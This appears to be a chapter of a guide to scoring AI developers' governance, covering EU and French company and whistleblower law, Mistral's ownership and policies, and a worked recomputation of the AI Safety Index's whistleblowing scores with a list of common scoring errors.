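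Becoming a société à mission does not protect a French company's chief executive from removal, even one who championed the mission. Shareholders of the food company Danone approved the status almost unanimously in June 2020. Nine months later, after activist investors had complained about returns, the board removed Emmanuel Faber, the chief executive who had pushed for the change. Danone kept the status.

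None of the nine companies in the index is known to use it. A scorer can check a French developer quickly, because company notices from Insee, the national statistics office, have a field for the status. Searching by registration number is safer than searching by name. For example, Insee's *Situation au répertoire SIRENE* (2026) for Mistral Capital Management concerns a financial firm unrelated to Mistral AI.

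### Foundations as owners

A foundation has no shareholders, so nobody can buy it or collect its profits as an owner. If it holds most of a company's votes, it can choose the directors and refuse a takeover. Foundation control is common in Denmark, where the Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the drug company Novo Nordisk. Danish foundations need official consent to change their purpose. This arrangement can score well on independence and enforceability if the foundation's purpose includes safety. Most such foundations were set up to protect a business and fund research or charity, and would not count.

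Owning most of a company's capital does not guarantee control either. The Robert Bosch Foundation holds about 94% of the capital of Bosch, the German engineering group, but a separate trust exercises nearly all the votes, so a scorer would be wrong to credit the foundation with control.

OpenAI is the only developer in the index controlled by a foundation. European startups can give up less control by granting an outside foundation a small stake with a veto over a few specified changes. Ecosia, a Berlin search engine, gave the Purpose Foundation such a veto to prevent the company from being sold. An AI company could use the same arrangement to protect its rules for releasing models. The founders would keep running the business, and investors could still buy most of the shares.

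### Works councils and employee directors

A works council is a body that employees elect to represent them to management. It differs from a union, which workers join individually. The workforce thresholds for works councils and the councils' powers vary a good deal between countries.

| Arrangement | When it applies | What it could do about a dangerous release | Known use by AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
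| French social and economic committee | Elections from 11 employees, wider powers from 50 | Ask questions, hire experts, give an opinion | Mistral is large enough to need one |
| German works council | From 5 permanent employees, if they choose to elect one | Very little, since its vetoes concern working conditions | Depends on whether staff have held an election |
| Employee seats on German supervisory boards | A third of seats above 500 employees, half above 2,000 | Question managers and vote | Large groups such as SAP, which also trains models for business data |
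| Employee seats on French boards | One or two in an SA with at least 1,000 permanent staff in France or 5,000 worldwide, over two years | Question managers and vote | None in the index, and an SAS is exempt |

Employee directors have the strongest position because they see board papers and vote on decisions, but they cannot outvote the shareholders' side. Even where employees hold half the seats in a German company, the shareholders' side can choose the chair, who has a casting vote. Employees may also want a release to succeed, since their jobs and often their share options depend on it. A scorer should credit their seats under board oversight only if the board handles model safety.

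Works councils cannot stop a release, so they score no points for authority on that item. They are more valuable for whistleblower protection. A French employer needs a labour inspector's permission to dismiss an elected works council member, which is stronger protection than Anthropic's published rules give its Responsible Scaling Officer. A safety engineer on the council could raise a colleague's concern without exposing the colleague.

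French committee members also have a right to alert the employer to a serious risk to public health or the environment from the products or manufacturing processes it uses. If the employer disagrees or does nothing for a month, they can refer the matter to the prefect, the state's local representative. The rule was written with chemicals and factories in mind and is untested for AI models, but invoking it would at least force management to answer.

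### How the Whistleblower Directive works

The EU adopted its Whistleblower Directive in 2019. A directive binds member states, which must write its rules into their own law, so a worker normally relies on the national statute.

1. **The reporter.** Protection covers employees, contractors, trainees, volunteers, shareholders, board members and suppliers' staff, as well as job applicants and former employees. It extends to colleagues and relatives who might suffer for the report.
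2. **The subject.** The report must concern a breach of EU law in a listed field, such as product safety, public health, data protection or network security. Conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules also counts. The reporter needs reasonable grounds to believe the information is true, and does not have to be right.
3. **The internal channel.** Employers with at least 50 workers must have one, and those with fewer than 250 may share resources for it. The employer must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of that. Member states decide whether employers have to accept anonymous reports.
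4. **The external channel.** The reporter can go straight to a public authority without trying the company first. The authority also has three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases.
5. **Going public.** Protection covers a public disclosure if the authority took no appropriate action in time, if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or if an external report would risk retaliation or have little chance of success.
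6. **Retaliation.** Dismissal, demotion, blacklisting and similar treatment are all unlawful, as are threats of them. Once the worker shows that they made a report and suffered harm, the employer has to prove that the harm had another cause. No contract can waive these rights, and reporters who meet the conditions are not liable for disclosing trade secrets.

The institute based two of its 29 sub-items on the deadlines in the third step. OpenAI scored 10 on both, and Google scored 2 on the three-month rule. Every other company scored zero on both, including Mistral, which is legally bound by the deadlines if it has at least 50 workers.

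### What French law adds

France's 2022 amendment to its whistleblower statute, known as the Waserman law, goes further than the directive in a way that is important for AI. It protects reports of "a threat or harm to the general interest" as well as reports of crimes and breaches of law. Whistleblowers must act in good faith and without direct payment.

The French text does not require a danger to be unlawful. Unlike the British statute, it does not require the danger to be likely either. A French court might still decide that a remote possibility is no threat. But an engineer in France who worries about a small chance of disaster has an argument under the ordinary statute that would be hard to make for colleagues in London or Hangzhou, or for those in San Francisco outside safety teams.

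French employers with at least 50 staff must consult the social and economic committee when they set up their reporting procedure. In smaller companies, workers can report to a manager or to the employer. Anyone may instead report to the competent authority, and the Defender of Rights, an independent public official, directs people who don't know which authority to contact. Obstructing a report is a crime, and courts can fine employers who bring abusive lawsuits against whistleblowers.

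The statute sets no specific fine for an employer that never creates a reporting channel, so the legal duty is poor evidence that a given company has one. It also excludes defence secrets, so an engineer whose concern rested on classified military work could lose its protection entirely. This could affect staff at Mistral, which signed a framework agreement with the French armed forces ministry in December 2025, according to Clubic's *Mistral AI, championne française de l'IA*.

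### Article 87 and the AI Office

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the developers of general-purpose models, opened a reporting channel in November 2025, but reporters had no automatic protection against retaliation until 2 August 2026. Before then they had to rely on confidentiality, as eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explained. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders, noted that reporters might already have been protected under another EU law covered by the directive.

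That interim period ended on 2 August, when the AI Office began enforcing the Act with national authorities, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The office can demand documents, test models, order corrections and fine a model provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It therefore has real power to act on a whistleblower's report about a developer.

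The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes an encrypted-style inbox for people with a professional connection to a provider. They can anonymously submit reports in any EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions. Whistleblowers receive confirmation within seven working days and learn within fourteen whether the office has authority to handle the report, according to eucrim. They get feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

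The office also runs a complaint tool for the general public and a channel for companies that build on others' models, according to CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations*. A scorer should not count either as a whistleblowing channel. The office's exclusive authority over AI systems, as distinct from models, includes systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. This would normally include Mistral's assistant.

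An engineer at Mistral who believed a smaller open model was dangerous might have no breach of the AI Act to report. Only providers of models with "systemic risk" have to assess and reduce the most serious dangers, and the Act presumes that status when training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Below that threshold, providers of open models are also exempt from some documentation duties. For that engineer, the French general-interest ground would matter more than Article 87, and reporting to a French authority would be safer.

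Staff at American and Chinese developers can also use the AI Office's reporting tool if their company offers general-purpose models in the EU. The tool therefore makes it easier for staff at most companies in the index to reach a regulator, and does little to distinguish Mistral from the others. Remedies differ because they depend on national courts and employment law. An engineer in Hangzhou could report to the AI Office but would still face China's secrecy laws.

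### How well the directive works in practice

The text of whistleblower law is much clearer than its enforcement. Member states had until December 2021 to put the EU Whistleblower Directive into national law, and most were late. In March 2025 the EU's Court of Justice fined five of them for the delay. Germany's fine was the largest, at €34 million. A Commission review in July 2024 found that all member states had adopted the directive's main provisions, but that several fell short on the subjects covered, the conditions for protection and the measures against retaliation.

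People seem to be using the French system. Whistleblower cases reaching the Defender of Rights more than doubled in 2023, to about 300. The increase could reflect greater trust or more retaliation, and the count does not show how many whistleblowers kept their jobs. Comparable EU-wide figures on job retention are lacking, and no AI engineer's claim has yet led to a well-known ruling.

A scorer can reasonably credit every developer with EU staff for an independent decision-maker and the reversed burden of proof, because both come from law that courts already apply. Credit for a working internal channel should require evidence from the company.

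### Mistral's owners and its Strategic Committee

Before Mistral's September 2026 funding round, its three founders held about 35.5% of the company and French early investors slightly more than 27%, according to Clubic. Samsung led the round, which raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. New investors included the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg, while the French public investment bank Bpifrance invested again, according to Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*.

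If the whole €3 billion bought new shares, those shares make up about 14% of the company, and the founders' stake would have fallen to roughly 30%. A similar figure was informative for Z.ai because Chinese law fixes the majority needed to change the articles. In an SAS, the statutes can set a different majority or give some shares extra votes, so a 30% stake indicates little about control unless the statutes' terms are known. Clubic reports that the founders keep operational control.

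ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, paid €1.3 billion in September 2025 for about 11% of Mistral and a seat on its Strategic Committee. ASML (2025) called the seat "an advisory role in Mistral AI's future strategy and technology decisions", and according to Clubic, ASML's representative, finance chief Roger Dassen, has no veto. The Decoder's *ASML becomes the largest shareholder in Mistral AI*, however, described it as a seat on the board. *La pépite tricolore Mistral AI boucle la plus grosse levée de fonds* (Rochefort, 2026) quotes Mistral's finance chief as expecting a *conseil d'administration*, or board of directors, to decide on any stock market listing. That term may be a loose translation, or Mistral's statutes may provide for a board alongside the committee.

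An American scorer relying only on press reports could easily have credited Mistral with an outside director. By ASML's description, its seat on Mistral's committee would score 1 for authority, and it fails an earlier test anyway because the committee has no known safety mandate. ASML is also a customer that wants better models for its own products.

Bpifrance's stake, like an ordinary state stake in a Chinese developer, earns no credit for safety. France can also review foreign takeovers in strategic sectors, but this power protects national control and does not give anyone a say over model releases.

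Mistral AI says its mission is to "make frontier AI open to all". As with Z.ai's stated purpose, making this mission binding would not make the company more cautious. The mission is also not a firm commitment. Clubic notes that Mistral launched Mistral Large as a proprietary model in February 2024, after presenting open models as the only credible alternative to an AI oligopoly.

### Mistral's whistleblower policy and its reply to the index

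The Future of Life Institute found no public whistleblower policy at Mistral, which averaged 0.5 out of 10 on policy quality. However, Mistral's Trust Center, a web page about its security controls, states that the company has "established a formalized whistleblower policy" and an anonymous channel "for users to report potential issues or fraud concerns". This wording closely matches a standard control in software that startups use to prepare for security audits. Like the one-line party clause in Chinese articles of association, it suggests that the company has met a formal requirement but reveals little about the channel.

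It is also unclear whether "users" includes staff, and "fraud" does not obviously cover model safety. AIWI rates this kind of disclosure, which reveals only that an internal policy exists, as insufficient. The institute gave Mistral 2 points for anonymous reporting, 2 for scope, and zero on the other 27 sub-items. The worked example covers whether those zeros are fair when the law requires some of the missing features.

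Mistral has a Code of Conduct that sets standards for the company and its suppliers, and anyone can download it from the Trust Center, according to Mistral AI's *Do you have a Code of Conduct?*. The institute's entry does not mention the code. A scorer should check whether the code specifies who receives reports and whether it covers concerns about models.

Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, although Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said his staff had tried "many, many times". When the news agency AFP asked about its last place, the company replied that the report's framework did not suit its approach to developing models, NDTV reported.

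The reply has some merit for technical items. A developer that gives away its weights cannot monitor how people use them, so an item on monitoring users will always count against it. The reply has much less merit for governance, because a company can answer questions about whistleblowing whether its models are open or closed. Mistral also sells proprietary models, and all three Chinese developers of open models scored higher overall.

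Open release makes these items more important, since nobody can recall downloaded weights. Mistral could have made a stronger objection by naming the items that assume a hosted model and proposing replacements.

### Aleph Alpha

Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg developer founded in 2019, is not covered by the index but is a useful German comparison because it has trained its own language models and is a GmbH. Investors in its 2023 funding round included Bosch, SAP and the Schwarz Group. A GmbH with fewer than 500 employees has no legal duty to create a supervisory board, so a scorer should start by checking whether the articles of association provide for an advisory board and what powers it has.

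Aleph Alpha does not have a mission lock merely because foundations own most of the capital of two of its investors, Bosch and the Schwarz Group. The foundations do not hold the votes in those groups, and the groups were minority investors in Aleph Alpha when they joined. Ownership may well have changed since 2023, and if another group has bought Aleph Alpha, the stopping level has moved to the buyer.

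Germany's 2023 whistleblower act sets a fine of up to €20,000 for employers that lack a required reporting channel, while France has no specific penalty. But the German act covers only reports of crimes and breaches of listed laws, not the threats to the general interest that French law also covers. An engineer in Heidelberg who reported a lawful but dangerous model would therefore have weaker protection than one at Mistral. The scorer should also check whether the German list includes the AI Act on the evidence date.

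Aleph Alpha and Mistral both signed the EU's Code of Practice, so both have accepted its risk governance standards in principle. But in 2024 Aleph Alpha shifted its emphasis from building larger models to software that helps companies and public bodies use them. If it no longer trains models near the frontier, a low governance score indicates less danger for Aleph Alpha than the same score would for Mistral.

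### What to ask of a company with few staff

The directive's 50-worker threshold reflects the cost of compliance for small employers. Headcount is a poor guide to safety risk, because a team of forty with enough computing power could train a model that endangers many people. The AI Act accordingly ties its strictest duties to computation, with no exemption for small teams. A scorer should therefore hold every company to the same levels of protection but accept cheaper ways of reaching them.

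| Item | Unreasonable to require from 30 people | Affordable alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Board oversight | A board risk committee | One outside expert whose consent the statutes require for a release |
| Mission lock | A foundation with its own staff | A veto share, or a clause in the statutes that founders alone cannot amend |
| Safety-team independence | A separate department | A named safety lead whom the founders cannot dismiss without the outside expert's consent |
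| Whistleblower protection | Full-time investigators | An outside lawyer who receives reports, and a published two-page policy |

Independence is the hardest of these for a small company to achieve. In a team of thirty, the safety lead probably knows the chief executive well and may own shares, and a complaint is easy to trace even with the name removed. An outside recipient for complaints therefore helps a small company more than a large group. The company should also tell staff which public authorities they can contact.

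None of this excuses Mistral, which says it operates in 20 countries and has more than 125 large customers. Its €21 billion valuation is hard to reconcile with the EU's usual definition of a small or medium-sized business, which sets limits of 250 staff and modest revenue or assets. Because Mistral is young and has grown fast, it may be fair to give it a year to set up a release committee. Publishing a policy it says it already has would take far less time.

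## Scoring silence and checking the result: a worked example

Mistral says it has a whistleblower policy, but outsiders cannot read it, so the company loses almost every mark in the whistleblowing-quality table of the AI Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute enters 0 for any of the table's 29 sub-items on which it has no information. A company that decided against an appeals process therefore gets the same mark as one that has never mentioned appeals.

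The table scores nine companies on 29 items, and 171 of its 261 cells contain a 0. Anthropic and OpenAI account for only 20 of these zeros. Both publish their full policies, so a scorer can treat most of the 20 as real gaps. xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral account for 129, and hardly any of those are based on a document showing that the company lacks the feature.

The rule has a sensible purpose, because companies would gain by publishing nothing if missing evidence earned an average mark. It also suits the indicator on policy transparency, which measures what companies publish. It works badly for policy quality, because a 0 looks like a judgement on a document that the institute's staff have never seen. The institute acknowledges in its list of limitations that poor transparency is hard to tell from poor practice when companies control what they disclose.

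### Unanswered surveys

Answering the institute's survey can raise a company's score considerably. Meta averaged 2.2 out of 10 on policy quality in the December 2025 edition, when it did not reply, and 4.7 in 2026, when it did. Its average on the four AI-specific items rose from 0 to 7.5. Meta may have improved its policies in the meantime, but some of those marks seem to rest on a protocol it was still developing. Google, unlike OpenAI, does not publish its full policy, but it scored slightly higher.

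Companies that don't answer the survey lose marks in two places. Their missing answers become zeros in the whistleblowing table, and the index's Information Sharing domain has an indicator for survey engagement. xAI failed to reply in 2026 but avoided most of the first penalty because the institute's staff reused its 2025 answers. DeepSeek had no earlier answers to reuse and received 29 zeros.

A fairer method would penalise the missing reply once, under survey engagement, and record the date and language of the request beside the blank cells. The rater could then send each company its draft column and allow a month for corrections. If a company still does not reply, a 0 is reasonable on items that are easy to disclose, such as how quickly it acknowledges a report. Old answers could be reused for one more edition, with their date shown, unless the company has a new owner. Under that rule,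 xAI's old answers could no longer be used, because SpaceX bought the company in February 2026.

### What silence can mean

The institute's reporting culture entries for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral are identical and list no public cases of retaliation, disputes over secrecy agreements or leaks. Some reviewers found "not much to evaluate", while others gave weight to the absence of reported incidents. The institute adds that a clean record doesn't demonstrate accountability or document a failure.

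How much a clean record is worth depends on how likely the public would be to hear of a bad one. Suppose a scorer starts by thinking there is a 40% chance that a company has punished a safety critic in the past two years. In a country where journalists and lawyers would bring half of such cases to light, hearing nothing should lower that estimate:

(0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6) = 0.25

If only one case in twenty would become public, the estimate barely moves:

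(0.4 × 0.95) / (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6) ≈ 0.39

The starting figures are invented, but with any plausible figures, Mistral's clean record deserves more weight than DeepSeek's, because French reporters can investigate Mistral and its French staff have legal protection if they speak out. It still deserves only modest weight, because the company has had little time to build up a record.

Restrictions on speech are a problem outside China too. Sarah Wynn-Williams's dispute with Meta became public because she had already published a book. A former employee who signed the same kind of agreement and kept to it would leave no public record. The institute's notes on good practice also treat few public leaks as a healthy sign, on the theory that the company has dealt with problems internally, but a company whose staff are too frightened to talk would also have few leaks.

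### Recording "unknown" apart from "absent"

The scorer can keep these cases apart with three entries and two totals.

| Entry | When to use it | Value in the low total | Value in the high total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Evidence shows that the feature is missing | 0 | 0 |
| U | The search found nothing either way | 0 | 10 |
| N | The company received a direct question and did not answer | 0 | 10 |

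The institute's rule produces the low total. The high total is the best score the company could have, given what outsiders know. Mistral has marks on two of the 29 items, so its low total is 0.1 and its high total is 9.6. DeepSeek's range is 0 to 10 because outsiders know nothing about its reporting policy. Anthropic's two totals are almost the same because its policy is public and most of its zeros reflect real gaps rather than missing information.

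A score range of 0 to 10 is too wide to rank a company, so a rater should also report how many items have evidence and leave unranked any company with evidence on fewer than some minimum, such as ten items. Under that rule, the table would rank Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, and list the others with a note on what is missing. A company could remove the note by publishing its policy.

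### Reproducing the printed scores

The institute sorts the 29 items into five groups of 8, 7, 5, 5 and 4. It averages the marks within each group and then averages the five results. For Anthropic, the marks for the eight items on reporting channels add up to 66, an average of 8.25. The other groups average 7, 3, 0 and 10.

(8.25 + 7 + 3 + 0 + 10) / 5 = 5.65, which the institute prints as 5.7.

Because the groups differ in size, the items carry different weights. Raising one AI item from 0 to 10 adds 0.5 to a company's total, while the same increase in one item on reporting channels adds 0.25.

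| Developer | Channels (8) | Protections (7) | Investigation (5) | System governance (5) | AI provisions (4) | Recomputed total | Printed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8.25 | 7.00 | 3.00 | 0 | 10.00 | 5.65 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 6.38 | 7.86 | 5.00 | 0 | 10.00 | 5.85 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 8.38 | 7.43 | 5.60 | 0 | 5.50 | 5.38 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 6.88 | 5.71 | 1.60 | 2.00 | 7.50 | 4.74 | 4.7 |
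| xAI | 2.63 | 2.00 | 1.20 | 0 | 0 | 1.17 | 1.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 1.63 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.5 |
| Mistral | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.5 |

DeepSeek and Z.ai score 0 throughout. Three companies' totals do not match their item marks in the institute's table. Google has 10 on all four AI items, but its printed group average is 9, the same as in the December 2025 edition. xAI's printed group averages and total also match the older edition. Mistral's match those of Alibaba, in the next column. Someone seems to have copied these cells without updating them, but the item marks could be wrong instead, so a scorer should ask the institute before publishing a correction. If the item marks are right, Google has the best whistleblowing policy in the index and Anthropic comes second.

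The row for anonymous two-way reporting needs checking for a different reason. OpenAI, Google and Meta each scored 10 on it in December 2025 and 0 in 2026. All three are unlikely to have closed their anonymous channels within months, and the institute credits the leading companies with anonymous options in its own findings. Mistral scored 2 on the same item for a single sentence on its website. The institute's staff may have started to require proof of two-way communication. If the older marks were right, OpenAI, Google and Meta would each gain 0.25.

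### Counting what the law guarantees Mistral

Twelve of the 29 items correspond to something that the EU's Whistleblower Directive requires, assuming that Mistral has at least 50 workers.

| Group | Items the directive covers |
|---|---|
| Channels | Wide range of protected people; information about outside authorities; a written or spoken route, with a meeting on request |
| Protections | Confidentiality; conditions for going public; a list of banned reprisals; no waiver by contract; a "reasonable grounds" standard |
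| Investigation | An impartial recipient; acknowledgement within seven days; feedback within three months |
| System governance | Records that the company keeps no longer than necessary |

The directive leaves anonymous reporting to member states and does not require an outside contractor, an appeal or monitoring after the investigation. Giving Mistral 10 on the twelve items and leaving its other marks alone produces these group averages:

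(4.25 + 7.14 + 6 + 2 + 0) / 5 = 3.88

The company's score would therefore be about 3.9 instead of the printed 0.5. Giving 5 on each of the twelve items produces about 2.0.

Neither figure is quite right. Full credit assumes that Mistral obeys the law, which is what the scorer is supposed to find out, and half credit is only a compromise. It is better to separate the rights the law gives workers directly from the duties the company must carry out. A worker whom Mistral dismisses for a protected report can go to court even if Mistral never wrote a policy, but will get an acknowledgement within seven days only if somebody at Mistral sends one.

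Six of the twelve items, the range of protected people and the five protections, mainly concern rights. Crediting only those six gives Mistral a score of 1.78. Since 2 August 2026 the directive has also covered breaches of the AI Act. This coverage fits the item on reporting AI risks to regulators and would add another 0.5, but it began after the institute's evidence cutoff, so the credit belongs in the next edition.

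### Applying the same rule to California and China

A rater who credits European law must also credit American law, or Mistral gains an advantage over its rivals unrelated to how well its staff are protected. California's SB 53 requires monthly updates, which more than meet the three-month feedback item, on which Anthropic scored 0. Raising that score to 10 lifts Anthropic's investigation average from 3 to 5 and its total to 6.05. With half credit, the total would be 5.85.

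The institute's extract from SB 53 supports credit on three more items: anonymous two-way reporting, protection for reports to regulators, and protection for reporting breaches of a safety framework. The full act might support others. The act covers only staff who work on safety incidents, so even these marks are generous. Google DeepMind's legal credit applies to its staff in California, since its London staff depend on British law.

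Chinese law adds nothing to this table because its protections for workers who report their employers do not cover AI staff in general. The table also omits labour arbitration and British and American tribunals, because none of the 29 items concerns a hearing before someone the employer does not control.

Z.ai gains instead from the anonymous anti-corruption channel in its *Environmental, Social and Governance Report*, which also lists grievance mechanisms among the company's channels for employees. The fairest marks are those the institute gave other companies for similar evidence. Alibaba scored 2 each for a code that outsiders can read, a way to report, a promise not to retaliate and an officer who receives reports. Mistral scored 2 for an anonymous channel and 2 for covering fraud. Z.ai earns 2 on each of these six items and perhaps 2 for training, since its directors and new employees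 receive some. That gives Z.ai 0.42, the same as Alibaba, whereas the institute printed 0 for Z.ai. Even a generous 5 on each of the seven items would give only about 1.0, because Z.ai does not show that the channel accepts reports about models.

| Developer | Printed | Items as listed | Legal rights and duties in full | Legal rights only | Beyond the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | 5.65 | 6.05 | 5.65 | 5.75 |
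| Google DeepMind | 5.6 | 5.85 | 6.42 | 5.85 | 6.18 |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | 5.38 | 6.13 | 5.88 | 5.50 |
| Meta | 4.7 | 4.74 | 5.89 | 5.24 | 5.51 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.17 | 2.82 | 2.17 | 1.30 |
| Mistral | 0.5 | 0.10 | 3.88 | 1.78 | 0.16 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Z.ai | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The table shows a second decimal place only so readers can check the arithmetic. For the last column, the scorer applies a version of the own-law rule, dropping the items that the law covers and averaging the rest of each group. From the fourth column on, Z.ai's figures include the marks from its filings.

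Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta stay well ahead of the others in every column, so their lead does not depend on how a rater treats the law. The order of these four changes, though. OpenAI comes first if a rater counts only legal rights, but is slightly behind Meta if the rater considers only what goes beyond the law. A gap of 0.3 between any two of the four therefore means little.

Mistral's score changes far more than any other company's, from 0.10 to 3.88 and back to 0.16. The 0.16 is the relevant figure for judging Mistral's managers. An engineer deciding whether Mistral is a safe place to raise a concern should look at 1.78 and also consider French law's wider protection for reports about the general interest, which the table leaves out.

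### Company structure on the five tests

The structure indicator has no sub-items, so the scorer can apply the five tests to whichever body is best placed to put safety ahead of revenue. Four companies cover the main difficulties. Anthropic has an unusual American structure, Google DeepMind is a unit inside a group, Z.ai is a Chinese listed company, and Mistral is a French simplified company.

| Test | Anthropic: Long-Term Benefit Trust | Google DeepMind: the body that approves releases | Z.ai: ethics committee, content harms only | Mistral: no body known |
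|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 1 | 2 | 2 | Blank |
| Independence | 4 | 1 | Blank | Blank |
| Authority | 2 | 2 | 2 | Blank |
| Enforceability | 2 | 2 | 3 | Blank |
| Visibility to outsiders | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Average or range | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 to 2.6 | 0 to 3.2 |

Anthropic's trustees have no stake in the company and choose their own successors, which earns the top mark for independence. They score lower on information, because the risk report reaches them after the decision. If it always arrived before the launch, the information mark would be 2 and the average 2.4. The 2 for authority is slightly generous, because a release needs the trustees' approval only in one narrow case, but they can also select directors who could replace the chief executive. A supermajority of stockholders can change the arrangement, so enforceability stays at 2.

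Google DeepMind keeps its group-level scores of 1 for independence and 2 for authority. It scores 2 for information because the approving body must judge the remaining risk acceptable before each release, and so must receive an assessment. Enforceability gets only 2 because Google can rewrite the framework that California would hold it to, and visibility gets only 1 because the company does not name the approving body.

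Z.ai's average is a range because one item, the committee's independence, is blank. If the committee's members are the managers who want the release, independence would score 0 and the cap would limit the average to 1.0. With the top mark for independence, the average would be 2.6. The company appoints the members but must include some outsiders, so a score of 1 or 2 is more likely, which would make the average 2.0 or 2.2. That is about as high as the average for Anthropic's trust, but it covers only harms such as unlawful content and privacy breaches, so Z.ai has no score for catastrophic risk.

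Mistral scores 0 for visibility because it publishes nothing about a body that oversees safety. The other four cells are blank because its statutes may have created such a body, and a scorer could fill in most of those cells by reading the statutes.

The choice of scoring rule changes the order of the four companies.

| Rule | Order on company structure |
|---|---|
| Same items | Anthropic first, with two of the three devices the indicator names; the others tie on none |
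| Equivalents, catastrophic risk | Anthropic 2.2, Google DeepMind 1.6; Z.ai and Mistral unranked |
| Equivalents, content harms | Z.ai at about 2.0 to 2.2; the others need evidence from outside their frontier safety rules |
| Own law | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Z.ai, Mistral |
| Description only | No order |

Under the own-law rule, Z.ai gets no credit for a committee that Chinese regulations require, though its company form gives it less room to experiment. Mistral ranks last because it has not shown that it used the freedom French law gives a simplified joint-stock company. This ranking is a judgement rather than a calculation, and reading Mistral's statutes could change it.

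Anthropic leads on catastrophic risk under every rule that produces a ranking, but it is ahead of Google DeepMind by only 0.6 on a four-point scale, and nearly all of that gap comes from the trustees' independence.

### Lower grades on the same evidence

The three Chinese developers' governance grades fell between December 2025 and July 2026, even though the evidence reviewers saw about them in the Future of Life Institute's two editions was almost word for word the same.

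| Developer | Governance grade, December 2025 | Governance grade, July 2026 | Policy-quality items that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | D | F | None |
| DeepSeek | D | F | None |
| Alibaba Cloud | D+ | D- | None |

The grading scale did not change either. The institute appears to round averages down to the next letter grade, because it reported Google's 2.68 for risk assessment in December as a C+. If so, a D means an average of at least 1.0 and an F means an average below 0.7, so Z.ai and DeepSeek each lost more than 0.3. That lowers a company's overall score by at least 0.05, five times the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba in 2026.

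A single reviewer could have caused a fall of that size. If five people graded governance, replacing one C- (1.7) with an F would lower the average by 0.34. With three reviewers, the minimum the December edition set for a domain score, it would lower the average by 0.57. The 2026 edition doesn't mention a minimum. Two members of the December panel had left by the summer and one new member had joined, but the institute does not publish who graded which domain.

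Reviewers may also have changed their minds for defensible reasons. The December edition had urged all three companies to publish a whistleblower policy, and none had done so by the following June. Other companies had improved, which can make a company that hasn't changed look worse. But neither reason fits a scale that the institute describes as absolute.

Another possibility is that reviewers changed how they treated Chinese law. In December the institute reported that reviewers had commended safety practices that Chinese regulation required. In its July recommendations, it discounted the companies' ratings as reflecting regulation more than leadership. If reviewers first credited legal protections and later credited only what companies did beyond them, these grades would have fallen without any new evidence. The published comments on governance do not settle whether this happened.

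The institute's staff were more consistent than the panel on these three companies, and gave them identical item marks in both editions. They were less consistent on xAI, whose 2025 survey answers they scored twice. Six of its 29 marks changed, by between 1 and 5 points, including confidentiality, which went from 0 to 4, and anonymous reporting, which went from 5 to 0. The changes mostly cancelled out, so the total moved by only about 0.1, but anyone comparing single items between editions would have seen improvements and setbacks that never happened.

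The institute could measure this directly by slipping one company's old, unchanged evidence into the next round and comparing the grades. It could also publish the highest and lowest grade in each domain, without names. Until then, readers should treat a difference of a third of a letter between two poorly documented companies as noise.

### Common errors and their signs

| Error | Sign |
|---|---|
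| Treating missing evidence as a missing safeguard | A column of zeros with no document named beside it |
| Copying an old or neighbouring figure | A total that the items do not reproduce, or group averages identical to another company's |
| Crediting one country's law and ignoring another's | One foreign company's score jumps while its rivals' scores stay put |
| Counting a legal duty as a working channel | Full marks for deadlines without any evidence that the company meets them |
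| Giving credit for plans | The evidence is in the future tense, as with Meta's protocol |
| Punishing the same silence twice | An unanswered survey lowers marks in two domains |
| Relying on expired evidence | The document is older than the product, or predates a change of owner |
| Crediting a body for harms it does not cover | High marks for authority, but no mandate or case that mentions the harm |
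| Changing the scoring rule between editions | The grade moves and the evidence does not |
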